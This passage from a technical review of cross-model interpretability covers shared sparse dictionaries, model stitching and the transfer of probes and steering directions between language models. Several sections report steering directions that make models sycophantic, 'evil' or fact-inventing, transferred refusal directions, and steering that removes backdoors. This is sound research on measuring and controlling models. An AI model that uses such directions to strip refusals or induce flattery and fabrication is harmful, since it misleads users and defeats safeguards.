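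Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial data with known answers. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in 256 dimensions and made about 50 of them exclusive to each of two simulated models. They then distorted the second model's directions with a random linear map and a shift, to imitate a difference in architecture. The dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard one, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, as is probably the case for real models. It also produced more false positives, which were exclusive entries that represented shared concepts or matched no concept. Such errors are expected when researchers fix the number of exclusive entries in advance, because training will fill those entries whether or not the networks differ that much. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the trade-off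 because they want to find unexpected differences between models, and a person can discard false positives later.

They devised an *exclusivity score* because real models come with no list of true concepts. They trained a separate linear map (with a shift) between the two models' activations and used it to convert an entry's direction from one model to the other. They then added the original direction to the first model's activations and the converted one to the second's, and asked Claude to rate from 1 to 5 how similar the changes in behaviour were. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. The reserved entries scored 5 more often than the most one-sided entries of the standard crosscoder did, while the shared entries of the two crosscoders scored almost identically.

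A high exclusivity score can also mean that the conversion failed. In one of Jiralerspong and Bricken's examples, a Llama entry for floating islands received the maximum score, although Qwen can presumably represent islands. Llama described a floating island resort when the entry's direction was added, while Qwen, given the converted direction, repeated that "the user is the user". Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that an "exclusive" direction is one with no linear counterpart in the other model, which may still have the concept.

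The most striking entries were one in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Adding either entry's direction to its own model strongly changed the answers in the expected way, while adding it to the other model had almost no effect. The Qwen entry appeared with all three seeds, and the Llama entry with two.

They also tested whether the shared part of the dictionary could translate a steering direction from Llama to Qwen. They started with a direction that makes Llama sycophantic (excessively agreeable and flattering), which they had found without using the crosscoder. No single entry was close to it; the highest cosine similarity was 0.38. They selected the ten shared entries whose Llama decoder vectors were most similar to the direction, averaged the corresponding Qwen vectors, weighted by similarity, and rescaled the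 result to the original length. Adding it to Qwen's activations made Qwen agree with and flatter the user much as Llama had. They made similar transfers with an "evil" direction and with one that makes a model invent facts.

This is better evidence than a relative norm of 0.5, because the crosscoder was not trained on these directions or their effects. But it comes from sample answers for three broad traits, not from success rates. A mixture of ten entries could also work even if several were poor matches. One of the ten for sycophancy was labelled as formal business correspondence.

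### A dictionary that works with one model at a time

Other designs give each network its own encoder, so that researchers can use the dictionary without running all the networks. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary on three vision models. At each step they picked one model at random, encoded its activations and used the result to reconstruct all three models' activations. Some of the shared features they found did not appear in dictionaries trained on a single model. They count this as an advantage, but it could also mean that joint training creates features. The method in *SPARC* (2025) computes a separate list of feature strengths for each network, adds the lists together and keeps the same top entries for every network.

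Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, combined elements of both methods in a dictionary for four language models of one to two billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. A training step works as follows:

1. Align the text. The models divide text into different tokens, so that "1989" may be one token in one model and "198" followed by "9" in another. The procedure extends each model's stretch of tokens until all four stretches spell the same text, then takes each model's activation at the last token.
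2. Encode each activation with that model's own encoder, which gives a strength for each of the 32,768 entries.
3. Divide each model's list of strengths by its overall length, add the four lists and keep the 128 entries with the largest sums. These normalised lists are the models' "votes".
4. Reconstruct each model's activation from its own strengths for the chosen entries, and also from each of the other models' strengths, rescaled to the right size.
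5. In half of the training steps, replace the joint vote with the choice of a single model picked at random.

The normalisation matters because typical activations differ in size by a factor of about a thousand between these models. Without it, Gemma accounted for 93 percent of the total vote. Suppose Gemma's strengths for three entries are (400, 300, 0) and Llama's are (0, 3, 4). The plain sum is (400, 303, 4), so the first entry wins because of Gemma alone. After normalisation, the strengths are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Their sum is (0.8, 1.2, 0.8), so the second entry wins, which is active in both models.

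When entries were selected separately for each model, the shared dictionary explained 80.3 percent of the variance on average. Separate dictionaries explained 83.1 percent, so the shared dictionary explained 96.6 percent as much as they did. Ognev and colleagues also inserted the reconstructions into the models and measured how well the models still predicted text. On a scale where 0 is the loss with a constant average activation and 1 is the loss of the intact model, the shared dictionary scored 0.957 and separate dictionaries scored 0.963.

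Entries in the shared dictionary also agreed much more closely across models than features matched between separately trained dictionaries. Ognev and colleagues correlated each entry's strengths in every pair of models over 300,000 positions in new text, and the typical entry had a correlation of 0.785. When they trained separate dictionaries and paired each feature with its best match in another model's dictionary, the typical correlation was 0.428.

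They also matched two dictionaries trained on Qwen3 from different seeds, a baseline that Peng and colleagues' comparison of Gemini and Nemotron lacked. The typical correlation was 0.77 within Qwen3 and 0.45 between models on the same text. This is only one pair of seeds, but it suggests that the seed accounts for only part of the mismatch between separate dictionaries. The shared dictionary matched different models about as well as separate dictionaries matched one model with itself.

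### Choosing jointly and choosing alone

The hardest test for a shared dictionary is to select entries using each model alone. The table gives the typical correlation of an entry's strengths between models, first when the selection uses all four models together and then when it uses each one alone.

| Method | Chosen jointly | Chosen alone |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 0.937 | 0.000 |
| SharedSAE | 0.901 | 0.785 |
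| Universal SAE | – | 0.000 |
| Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards | – | 0.428 |

On the joint measure alone, SPARC would seem the better method. But joint choice produces high correlations almost regardless of what the networks represent. Suppose the joint vote selects an entry at 1 percent of positions, and its strengths there are completely unrelated in two models, each with a standard deviation of half its mean. Everywhere else, both strengths are zero. If p is the share of positions, μ the mean strength when the entry is selected and σ the standard deviation, the correlation over all positions is

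(1 − p)μ² / ((1 − p)μ² + σ²) = 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.25) ≈ 0.80.

The shared zeros alone produce a correlation of 0.80. If each model chose its entries independently, the correlation would be zero.

SPARC found a core of about 7,600 entries shared by its four models, despite its score of zero. When 128 entries were selected separately for each model on a token, all four selections had 49 in common on average, compared with 59 for SharedSAE. But Gemma used only 7,719 entries in total, while OLMo used 31,097. In pairs that included Gemma, the typical correlation over the entries Gemma used was 0.74 to 0.77. In the other pairs, most of the measured entries were rare ones that did not agree, which brought the median down to zero. The joint vote hid this disagreement outside the shared core.

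The comparison is also somewhat uneven. For these correlations, Ognev and colleagues used a version of SPARC trained for 8 passes over the data and a universal SAE trained for 32, but they trained SharedSAE until it stopped improving, at about 60 passes. Longer training would probably not make SPARC competitive, since after 64 passes it still explained only 25 percent of Gemma's variance when features were selected using Gemma alone.

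To meet the fourth criterion, a match must hold when each network is read separately. Each network needs its own encoder, which selects dictionary entries from that network's activations alone, on text not used to train the dictionary. Matched entries should agree across networks more than mismatched entries do, and more than entries from separate dictionaries that are matched afterwards. A standard crosscoder is poorly suited to this test because it computes each feature activation from both networks together.

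SharedSAE passes this test for these four models. Mismatched entries of similar frequency had correlations of about zero, and the typical correlation was still 0.72 on Wikipedia text, which the dictionary was not trained on. Ognev and colleagues also trained dictionaries on three of the models, then froze the dictionaries and fitted only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. The new model's correlations with the others were again typically 0.785. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports that a dictionary trained on four models stayed shared when OLMo was added later.

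The test reduces the influence of joint training but doesn't remove it, since the training rewards encoders whose output can reconstruct the other models. When Ognev and colleagues dropped that part of the loss in an earlier, smaller version, the typical correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70. Of an entry's 50 strongest examples, the number shared by all four models fell from 20 to 10. The method therefore produces some of the agreement, although most of the correlation remained without that part of the loss.

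### What a shared description leaves open

A dictionary entry may match across two networks when read from each one separately, yet still describe them in terms that neither uses. In the earlier example, each network had a pair of neurons that divided dogs, one pair by breed and the other by the direction the dogs face. A shared dictionary could contain an entry for "dog" whose encoder adds the two neurons in each network. Read separately, the entry would have a correlation of exactly 1 between the networks, even if neither ever used "dog" as a single quantity.

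Variance explained helps detect this problem, because the "dog" entry accounts for only 47 percent of each neuron's variance. In SharedSAE, by contrast, the entries that all four models chose for the same token explained 72.5 percent of the variance on their own, nearly as much as the same number of each model's own strongest entries (74.6 percent). Most of what the dictionary captures is therefore in entries the models agree on.

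But a quantity can explain much of a network's variance and still have no effect on its output. Networks A and B in the worked example both contain h2, which cancels out or goes unused. A shared dictionary could represent h2 perfectly in both, and that match would pass every test in this section. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2024 that each step from neurons to features to crosscoders moves the description farther from the literal network.

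A useful control would be to train a shared dictionary on a language model and a copy of it with random weights. The random copy has learned nothing, but its activations still carry information about the text. If an encoder could extract many of the trained model's features from the copy's activations, then reading the same features separately from two networks would be too weak a test of a match, because the networks could pass just by having that information in their activations.

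Ognev and colleagues tested more directly whether shared entries have the same effect in different models. They added the same entry's direction to each model and listed the 30 tokens whose probability score rose most. Two models typically had 19 percent of these tokens in common, compared with none for mismatched entries. That is an underestimate, since an entry about rock layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma but the Chinese equivalent in Qwen3. When they steered the models with 12 shared entries at moderate strength, the intended concept appeared in an additional 30 to 42 percent of texts, depending on the model, but the texts became less coherent. Entries for geology and for text in capital letters worked in all four models, while those for religion, war reporting and nutrition worked in three. Entries that detected particular kinds of token, such as the names of months, did not make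 any model write about those tokens at any strength tested.

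## Replacing part of one network with part of another

Two networks can have similar activations that neither could use in place of its own, which is why the fifth criterion requires interchangeable states. Researchers test this by *stitching*. They join the lower layers of one network, the *sender*, to the upper layers of another, the *receiver*, through a small trainable map. If L is the sender's lower part, U the receiver's upper part and S the map, the stitched network computes

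F(x) = U(S(L(x))).

L and U stay frozen, and training adjusts only S, which is usually linear. The *stitching penalty* is F's error on new inputs minus the intact receiver's error on the same inputs, and a penalty near zero counts as success. If the receiver gets 5 percent of images wrong and F gets 8 percent wrong, the penalty is 3 percentage points.

### The early results and what researchers inferred

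Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). Their receiver was AlexNet, which misclassified 43 percent of ImageNet photographs. One sender was also trained on ImageNet, and another was trained on photographs of places. Without a map, the hybrids misclassified more than 99 percent of images. The table gives the error rates after Lenc and Vedaldi trained a map using ImageNet labels.

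| Stitched after | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on places |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 43% | 43% |
| conv2 | 46% | 47% |
| conv3 | 46% | 50% |
| conv4 | 46% | 54% |
| conv5 | 50% | 65% |

The first two layers were almost interchangeable, whatever the sender network was trained on. The later layers were less so, which fits the idea that they are more specialised.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, stitched together networks trained from different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy fell by at most about 3 points, whichever layer they stitched at. A sender trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver trained on 10,000. Even a network that had learned only to tell animals from objects had early layers as good as those of an ordinary classifier. They took these results as support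 for the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same representations.

In the same year, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compared two ways of finding S. *Task training* adjusts S until the stitched network gives the right answers, or the same answers as the receiver. *Direct matching* ignores the upper layers and minimises

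‖S(L(x)) − R(x)‖²

over many inputs, where R(x) is the receiver's own activation for x at the layer where the networks join. Task training worked well on several image classifiers. The worst case, after the first layer of a ResNet-20, still had 80 percent of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching did worse, and at several layers accuracy collapsed. Csiszárik and colleagues started task training from the exact solution to direct matching, which avoided the poor local optima that had troubled Li and colleagues' linear maps.

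The inference from such results to shared information has four steps:

1. The stitched network performs as well as the receiver.
2. The map is too simple to do the task itself.
3. The receiver's upper layers can perform well only if they get the kind of information that its own lower layers supply.
4. Therefore the sender's lower layers supply the same information.

Bansal and colleagues supported the claim about the map by stitching an untrained network into a trained one, which produced a high penalty, especially at later layers. They had less support for the claim about the upper layers. They wrote that two networks with very different internal representations "would fail to be stitching connected", but did not test this on networks they knew to use different information.

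### A digit classifier that works without digits

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, put coloured backgrounds behind handwritten digits and trained one network to classify by shape and another by colour. They then stitched the colour network into the shape network, using images in which each digit always had its own colour, so that either cue gave the right answer. At every layer they tried, the stitched network was more accurate than the shape network.

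The colour network might have let some information about shapes through without using it. To exclude this, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and stitched it into a classifier of greyscale digits. They also trained and tested the map on plain patches, so no digit appeared in the data for either the sender or the map. The digit classifier was 99.0 percent accurate on digits. The stitched network was 100 percent accurate on colours at every layer, with the digit classifier's upper layers now outputting "0" for one colour and "1" for another.

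They then replaced the sender with random data, drawing ten random vectors, one per class, and making 6,000 noisy copies of each. These also stitched fully into a digit classifier. In an ImageNet classifier with an accuracy of 76 percent, clusters of noise scored 97 to 100 percent at the four later positions but below 5 percent at the first two.

This works because the upper layers of a classifier divide activation space into regions, one for each answer. To score perfectly, S only has to move each of the sender's clusters into a different region. Ten random cluster centres c₁, …, c₁₀ in a wide layer are almost certainly linearly independent. If they are, then for any ten targets t₁, …, t₁₀ there is a linear map with S(cᵢ) = tᵢ for each i. When the clusters are tight, the points around each centre land in the same region as the centre. Smith and colleagues checked this explanation by adding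 more noise around the centres, and accuracy fell as the clusters began to overlap. Their experiments used maps more restricted than a general linear map, with the same weights applied at every position in the image. This may be why noise failed in the early layers of the ImageNet classifier, although Smith and colleagues suspect that longer training would have helped.

Task training also leaves open which cluster goes to which region. Ten clusters can be paired with ten regions in 3.6 million ways, and the labels used to train the map determine which pairing it learns. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself and trained the map on labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. The stitched network learned to give the shifted labels too, especially when the stitch was in the later layers.

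The receiver's upper layers therefore don't need the information they were trained on. Bansal and colleagues' control could not have revealed this because it used an untrained network, which, unlike every successful classifier, does not sort its inputs into classes.

Each of the two main experiments has a weakness that the other lacks. Stitching the colour network into the shape network followed the usual procedure, but information about shapes may have leaked. The experiment with plain patches ruled out a leak, but only by training the map on a different task from the receiver's. Together they make a strong case against the inference, at least for classifiers with few classes. However, stitching does not always succeed. A sender trained on images with misleading textures reached at most 49 percent when stitched into the ImageNet classifier. Misleading success should also be less likely with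 language models, because they choose among tens of thousands of tokens. That is usually far more than a layer has dimensions, and a linear map can't send that many clusters to arbitrary places.

### Fitting the map to activations

Task training can succeed by giving the receiver activations unlike any it normally produces. In the worked example, networks A and B both output h1, and B computes it as (g1 + g2)/√2. The correct map from A to B is a rotation with a flip, but the map

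S(h1, h2) = (√2·h1, 0)

also gives B the right output every time. Under this map g2 is always zero, whereas B's own g2 varies as much as g1. The error in each unit, (h1 − h2)/√2 apart from its sign, has a variance of 1, the same as the unit itself, so the variance explained is zero. Task training has no reason to prefer the rotation. Csiszárik and colleagues observed a milder version of this in real networks: as task training improved the stitched network's answers, the fit to the receiver's activations got worse.

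Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, measured how far the outputs of task-trained maps differ from the receiver's normal activations. For each layer, they trained a detector to tell normal activations from abnormal ones. The detectors identified most activations that came through task-trained maps, in many cases without error. They sometimes did so even when Balogh and Jelasity stitched a layer to itself and started training from a map that changed nothing.

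They also checked which layer each method rates as most similar to a given layer. This should be the layer itself when the comparison is within one network, and the layer at the same depth when it is between two networks trained from different seeds. The table shows how often each method was right for two image classifiers, a ResNet-18 with eight blocks and a small vision transformer with twelve.

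| Method | One network: ResNet | One network: transformer | Two seeds: ResNet | Two seeds: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task training | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, judged by fit | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8% | 12.5% | 8% |

With task training, a layer often scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself, so task training is not a valid way to measure similarity. This never happened with direct matching. Between transformers trained from different seeds, though, neither kind of stitching achieved accuracy much better than guessing.

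Direct matching should rule out the more artificial counterexamples, because the target for each input is the receiver's own activation for that input. The target for an image of a 7 is the activation for a 7, so the labels can't shift. Direct matching should also rule out the plain patches of colour, since a digit classifier would not respond to them as it does to ten different digits.

But two networks can still pass direct matching while using different cues, as Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) found in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They marked each CIFAR-10 image with a coloured pixel that revealed its class and trained a sender that relied on the pixel. When they stitched the sender into an ordinary classifier at a late layer, the stitched network agreed closely with that classifier, even with direct matching. This is probably because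 a classifier's late activations for one class lie close together, so anything that reveals the class, including a pixel, is enough to predict them fairly well.

Direct matching can also fail between compatible networks. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched two large vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, which had been trained on different data with different methods. Direct matching left only tiny errors where the models joined, but the receiver's remaining layers could turn these into large errors at the final layer, especially when the stitch was at an early layer. Training the map to reproduce the receiver's final activations worked better.

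Their results also show that a failed stitch is weak evidence that two networks differ. They stitched the early layers of DINOv2 into SigLIP2 after the second layer and tested the result on satellite images. Training the map on the task from a random start gave 25 percent accuracy. Starting from a map that already matched the final activations gave 52 percent, with the same two models and the same kind of map. Balogh and Jelasity still consider task training suitable for showing that two networks are *not* similar, but this holds only if the training has found a good map.

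Mai and colleagues' map was a small network with a ReLU, which can do more than a linear map. To check whether this extra capacity explained the stitched models' accuracy, they inserted the same kind of map into each model by itself. The stitched models were more accurate than either of these controls, so the extra capacity doesn't explain their success. But it doesn't follow that the two models use the same information.

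### Inputs that the sender cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a stricter requirement, *forward–backward compatibility*. "Forward" refers to what the receiver does with the sender's activations. "Backward" refers to the inputs that could have produced those activations, and does not mean that the networks swap roles. If the sender gives two inputs the same activation, the receiver should also treat them alike. The test works as follows:

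1. Take a training image x. Start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activation for the result, x′, is almost the same as for x.
2. Run the receiver on x′ and record its response.
3. Train S so that the stitched network reproduces this response. Repeat this for the whole training set.
4. Measure how well the stitched network agrees with the receiver on ordinary images.

Suppose the sender classifies by background colour and the receiver by the shape of the digit. The image x′ may then have the right colour but random specks where the digit should be. S learns to reproduce the receiver's useless response to the specks, so the stitched network fails on ordinary images. If both networks ignore the same things, the receiver responds to x′ as it does to x, and S learns the correct responses. The method works only if S learns from the receiver's responses. When Athanasiadis and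 colleagues trained S on the true labels instead, the sender that relied on the pixel passed again.

With the new procedure, that sender's agreement with the ordinary classifier fell to chance in the deep layers. The senders also ranked in a sensible order. Agreement was highest for the classifier itself, followed by a copy trained from another seed, a network trained by a different method, and the network that relied on the pixel. In another experiment, neither network had been trained on data with the coloured pixels. Maps from ordinary stitching still learned to exploit the pixels, but the new procedure greatly reduced this, often to almost nothing.

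Stitching had suggested that ordinary classifiers are functionally similar to *robust* ones, which have learned to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images. With the new test, Athanasiadis and colleagues instead found that the two kinds differ and that similarity was highest between two robust networks.

The test may be too strict because its artificial images begin as noise and need not resemble photographs. Two networks could use the same information in photographs but respond differently to these images, which would lower their score. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to settle such cases. They studied only image classifiers.

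In another respect the test is too lenient, because it does not penalise a sender for keeping information it doesn't use. If the sender's lower layers discard nothing, only x itself produces the activation for x, and the test reduces to ordinary stitching. A sender whose lower layers carry both colour and shape could therefore pass with a receiver that uses shape, even if the sender's own upper layers use only colour.

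### A close fit that the receiver cannot use

*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, June 2026) reports the opposite failure, a good fit with poor performance. Zhang and Xin trained a linear map from a layer two thirds of the way through Pythia-160M to the corresponding layer of Pythia-410M. After they scaled all activations to length 1, the translated activations had an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 with Pythia-410M's own, and the map explained 88% of the variance.

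They then gave both models 396 questions that require combining several facts, and replaced the receiver's activations at that layer with translated ones. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right word or phrase.

| Activations used in the receiver | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Its own, untouched | 8.84% |
| Its own, taken out and put back | 8.84% |
| Translated | 0.25% |
| Translated and rescaled to the usual length | 0.76% |
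| Translated from a different question | 0.59% |
| Random vectors of the usual length | 0% |

Putting the receiver's own activations back did no harm, so the procedure itself did not cause the damage. Part of the problem was that the translated vectors were too short. Their average length was 0.85, compared with 68.7 for the receiver's own, because the map had been trained only on vectors of length 1. But rescaling them raised the number of correct answers only from about one to three, compared with 35 for the unmodified model. Using translations from other questions instead of the correct ones changed the number of correct answers by less than one per run. Zhang and Xin take this result as a sign that a translation carries something specific to its question, but the difference is so small that the translations may have carried nothing useful about the question.

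A cosine of 0.97 is weaker evidence of a match than it seems. Two vectors of equal length with that cosine differ by about a quarter of their length. If all of a layer's activations share a large common part, even mismatched pairs will have a high cosine, as happened with the GTE embeddings in Jha and colleagues' study. Measuring the cosine between mismatched pairs would show how much of the 0.97 comes from such a common part.

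The 12 percent of variance that the map missed may also affect the output more than the 88 percent it captured. In the worked example, network C computes its output from its low-variance unit alone. A map that reproduces only the other unit explains 99 percent of the variance, but the resulting output is always zero.

The experiment covers one pair of models, one layer and one task, and the receiver could answer fewer than one question in ten even before the replacement. The sender is also the smaller model and may not have computed what the receiver needed at that point, in which case no map could have succeeded. Results with other language models have been better. *One Adapter Pair per Model* reports that one model's upper layers could make predictions from another's translated activation, though only for models selected in advance as compatible.

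Fit and task performance are thus separate tests. A map from A to B can produce perfect answers while explaining none of the variance, and a map to C can explain 99 percent of the variance while producing no answer. Passing both tests is better evidence than passing only one, but it doesn't show that two networks use the same information, because the sender that relied on a pixel did well with direct matching in late layers.

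Researchers who know which cues might differ could separate them after stitching. For the coloured digits, they would train the map on images in which colour and digit agree, then test the stitched network on images in which they conflict. If the stitched network classified these images by colour and the receiver classified them by digit, the two would be using different information. This test would not need artificial images made from noise.

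## Whether probes and steering directions carry over

The sixth criterion tests whether individual features match, which stitching can't show because it replaces a whole activation. Researchers read a feature with a probe and change it by adding a steering direction to the activations. Two features match if reading them gives the same result in both networks and changing them has the same effect.

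Probes and steering directions need different conversions. Suppose a linear map M turns the first network's activations x into the second's, so that y = Mx. Adding u to x moves y by Mu, so the steering direction u becomes Mu. A probe with weights w computes w·x. Since x = M⁻¹y, the weights that give the same output from y are (M⁻¹)ᵀw. In the worked example, the map from network A to network C multiplies the second unit by ten. A steering direction of (1, 1) in A therefore becomes (1, 10) in C, but a probe with weights (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.1). The two conversions are the same for every vector only if M is a rotation or reflection.

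A probe can carry over perfectly even when the feature affects the two networks' outputs differently. Network A outputs h1, while another network with the same hidden units could output h1 + h2. A probe for h2 would be exact in both, but adding 1 to h2 would change only the second network's output. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of 16 language models and 800 reasoning problems, reports a real case of this kind, in which the models shared information that had little causal influence on their predictions.

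### Transfer within a model family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, worked with three pairs of related models: Pythia-70m and 160m, GPT-2 Small and Medium, and Gemma-2-2B and 9B. For each pair, they fitted an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) in each direction between the two models' activations. They trained the maps to minimise the error in the predicted activations and to undo each other.

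To move an SAE to the larger model, they converted the larger model's activations to the smaller model's space, applied the SAE, and converted the result back. The conversions are affine, so the three steps combine into one new SAE. It reconstructed activations worse than an SAE trained for the larger model, partly because its directions span no more dimensions than the smaller model has. But training that started from it needed 30 to 50 percent less computation than training from scratch to explain about 90 percent of the variance.

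Chen and colleagues tested probes on the Pythia pair with eight yes-or-no classification tasks. A probe trained on the smaller model's full activations was about as accurate on converted activations from the larger model as a probe trained on the larger model itself. On the Gemma pair, they tested steering directions that make a model answer in another language. The converted direction worked as well as the model's own for some languages and hardly worked for others. Steering tended to work better for more common languages. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

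To find out which features transfer poorly, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. They called a feature *structural* if it fired on every version, as a detector for the last comma in a list would, and *semantic* if it fired on only some. They then compared each feature's estimated contribution to the next-token prediction in GPT-2 Small and, after conversion, in GPT-2 Medium. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features transferred either very well or hardly at all. They suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific semantic directions.

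One structural feature partly failed the criterion. In GPT-2 Small, it switched off an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. When converted for GPT-2 Medium, it switched off a head there but also switched another on.

### Transfer between families

Oozeer and colleagues (2025) moved steering directions between models of up to 3 billion parameters. Some directions controlled refusal, and others removed backdoors, which are hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour. The transfer failed for some pairs of models, and *One Adapter Pair per Model* cites the study as evidence that some models are hard to align.

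Later attempts show why steering experiments need controls. Syed (2026) mapped a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families. The direction changed behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. Agarwal (2026) tested all 20 ordered pairs of five models. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), converted directions had a win rate of 71.0 percent, against 68.0 percent for the models' own directions and 65.7 percent for the baseline. The advantage was not statistically significant.

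Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, ran a larger test with such controls on 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They fitted linear maps on unlabelled prompts and used them to transfer three tools between models: a refusal direction (the average activation for harmful requests minus that for harmless ones), a direction that picks out correct answers, and a probe for sentiment. They measured *recovery*, the transferred tool's effect as a share of that of the receiving model's own tool. If a model refuses 2 percent of harmless requests normally, 66 percent with its own direction and 45 percent with a transferred one, recovery is (45 − 2)/(66 − 2), or 67 percent.

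The table gives average recovery for different sets of prompts used to fit the map. ARC and TruthfulQA are sets of multiple-choice questions. For sentiment, the figure is the difference in accuracy from the model's own probe.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal steering | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | −7.8 points |
| The same, plus prompts of the kind the tool works on | 102% | 88% | 98% | +0.2 points |
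| The same, with the extra prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | −0.9 points |
| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | −32.0 points |

Random directions recovered at most 1 percent of refusal steering. Armstrong and colleagues explain the differences in recovery by *coverage*. They fitted their maps with a penalty λ on large weights. If the two models correspond linearly, the fitted map keeps s/(s + λ) of each principal direction of the training activations, where s is the sum of their squared variation along it. With λ = 1, the map keeps 95 percent of a direction if s is 19 and nothing if s is 0. Mathematics problems vary little in how harmful they are, so a map fitted on them nearly erases the refusal direction. The coverage score of a probe or steering direction is the share of its length that survives this shrinkage. Refusal directions that scored at least 0.95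 recovered 99 percent on average, and those that scored below 0.8 recovered 4 percent.

The 102 percent is weaker evidence of a match than it looks. If the map's training prompts include harmful and harmless requests, the map learns to send each group's activations in one model to the same group's activations in the other. It then also sends the difference between the groups in the first model to the corresponding difference in the second, whatever else the models have in common. Smith and colleagues used the same freedom to stitch clusters of random noise into a digit classifier. Armstrong and colleagues' controls with random source directions don't rule this out, because they used the map fitted on ordinary questions. A better control would carry over a refusal direction from a model with random weights, using the same harmful and harmless prompts. The 54 percent from the map fitted on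 ordinary questions largely avoids the problem, so I take it as the better estimate of how much the models share.

### One common space for many models

Converting activations directly between ten models would require 90 separate maps, one for each ordered pair. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (August 2026) replaces them with a common space, the Universal Activation Bus. Each model has one linear adapter that carries its activations into the space and another that carries them out. All the models share two small nonlinear networks that process activations on the way in and out.

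The researchers trained the Bus on activations from halfway through Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B. They trained it to reconstruct each model's activations from that model's own activations and from those of the other models, and to place activations for the same text close together in the common space. They then froze everything and added OLMo-2-7B by training only its two adapters on unlabelled text.

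To test the space, they took one model's encoding of a text and looked for the nearest of another model's encodings of 3,600 texts. On new documents of the kind used in training, the nearest encoding was of the same text 99.6 to 100 percent of the time. On new kinds of text, this fell to between 61 and 79 percent, though the right text was among the nearest ten 80 to 91 percent of the time. These texts came in nine groups of 400 similar ones, so many of the errors were probably matches to a similar text.

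Probes carried over well. The researchers trained one probe for each of nine properties, such as toxicity and sentiment, on the four original models together. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. These shared probes averaged 0.966 on the original models, compared with 0.963 for probes trained separately on each model. On OLMo, which was not used in training the probes, they averaged 0.959.

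A more complex tool, which describes activations of Qwen2.5-7B in words, carried over less evenly. A classifier trained on those descriptions identified the property involved 95 percent of the time. With activations converted from OLMo, accuracy was 85 percent, but only 6 percent for sentiment. The shared sentiment probe still had an AUROC of 0.968 on OLMo, so one tool may miss information in the common space that another can detect.

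The study did not test steering, but it ran one model's state through another's upper layers. For 1,000 texts per pair of models, the researchers replaced the receiving model's activation at the last token with one converted from the other model. The receiving model predicted the same next token as it would have on its own in 72 to 88 percent of cases, while the two intact models agreed in only 59 to 67 percent. This looks much better than Zhang and Xin's result with Pythia, but the test was lenient because the receiving model kept its own activations for every earlier token, which its upper layers could use. Inserting a state from an unrelated text would show how much the converted state contributed.

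### What the compatibility screen measured

All these results come from models that passed a screen. For each candidate model, the researchers fitted a linear map from it to Llama-3.2-3B on 40,000 text positions, then tested whether the map could find the right match among 4,096 new positions. They kept the candidates whose maps did so more than half the time.

| Candidate | Right match found | Variance explained, Llama to candidate | Variance explained, candidate to Llama |
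|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 99.6% | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Falcon3-3B | 99.3% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 98.9% | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.6% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 4.7% | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.6% | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.7% | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0% | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.1% | 0.30 | −1.33 |

Five of nine candidates failed, and none came near the threshold. The same candidates passed and failed when Qwen replaced Llama as the reference. The researchers had selected the Bus's models for nearly the same ability, so its near-perfect retrieval can't show how common such matches are. Ten more models later joined the Bus successfully, but all came from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon lines.

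The gap between the groups is partly due to the test. The prediction only has to be more similar to the right text than to any of the thousands of wrong ones, so a moderately better map can raise the score from near zero to near 100 percent. The variance explained by the maps from Llama to each candidate forms a more continuous range, with Apertus at 0.30 and OLMo at 0.35.

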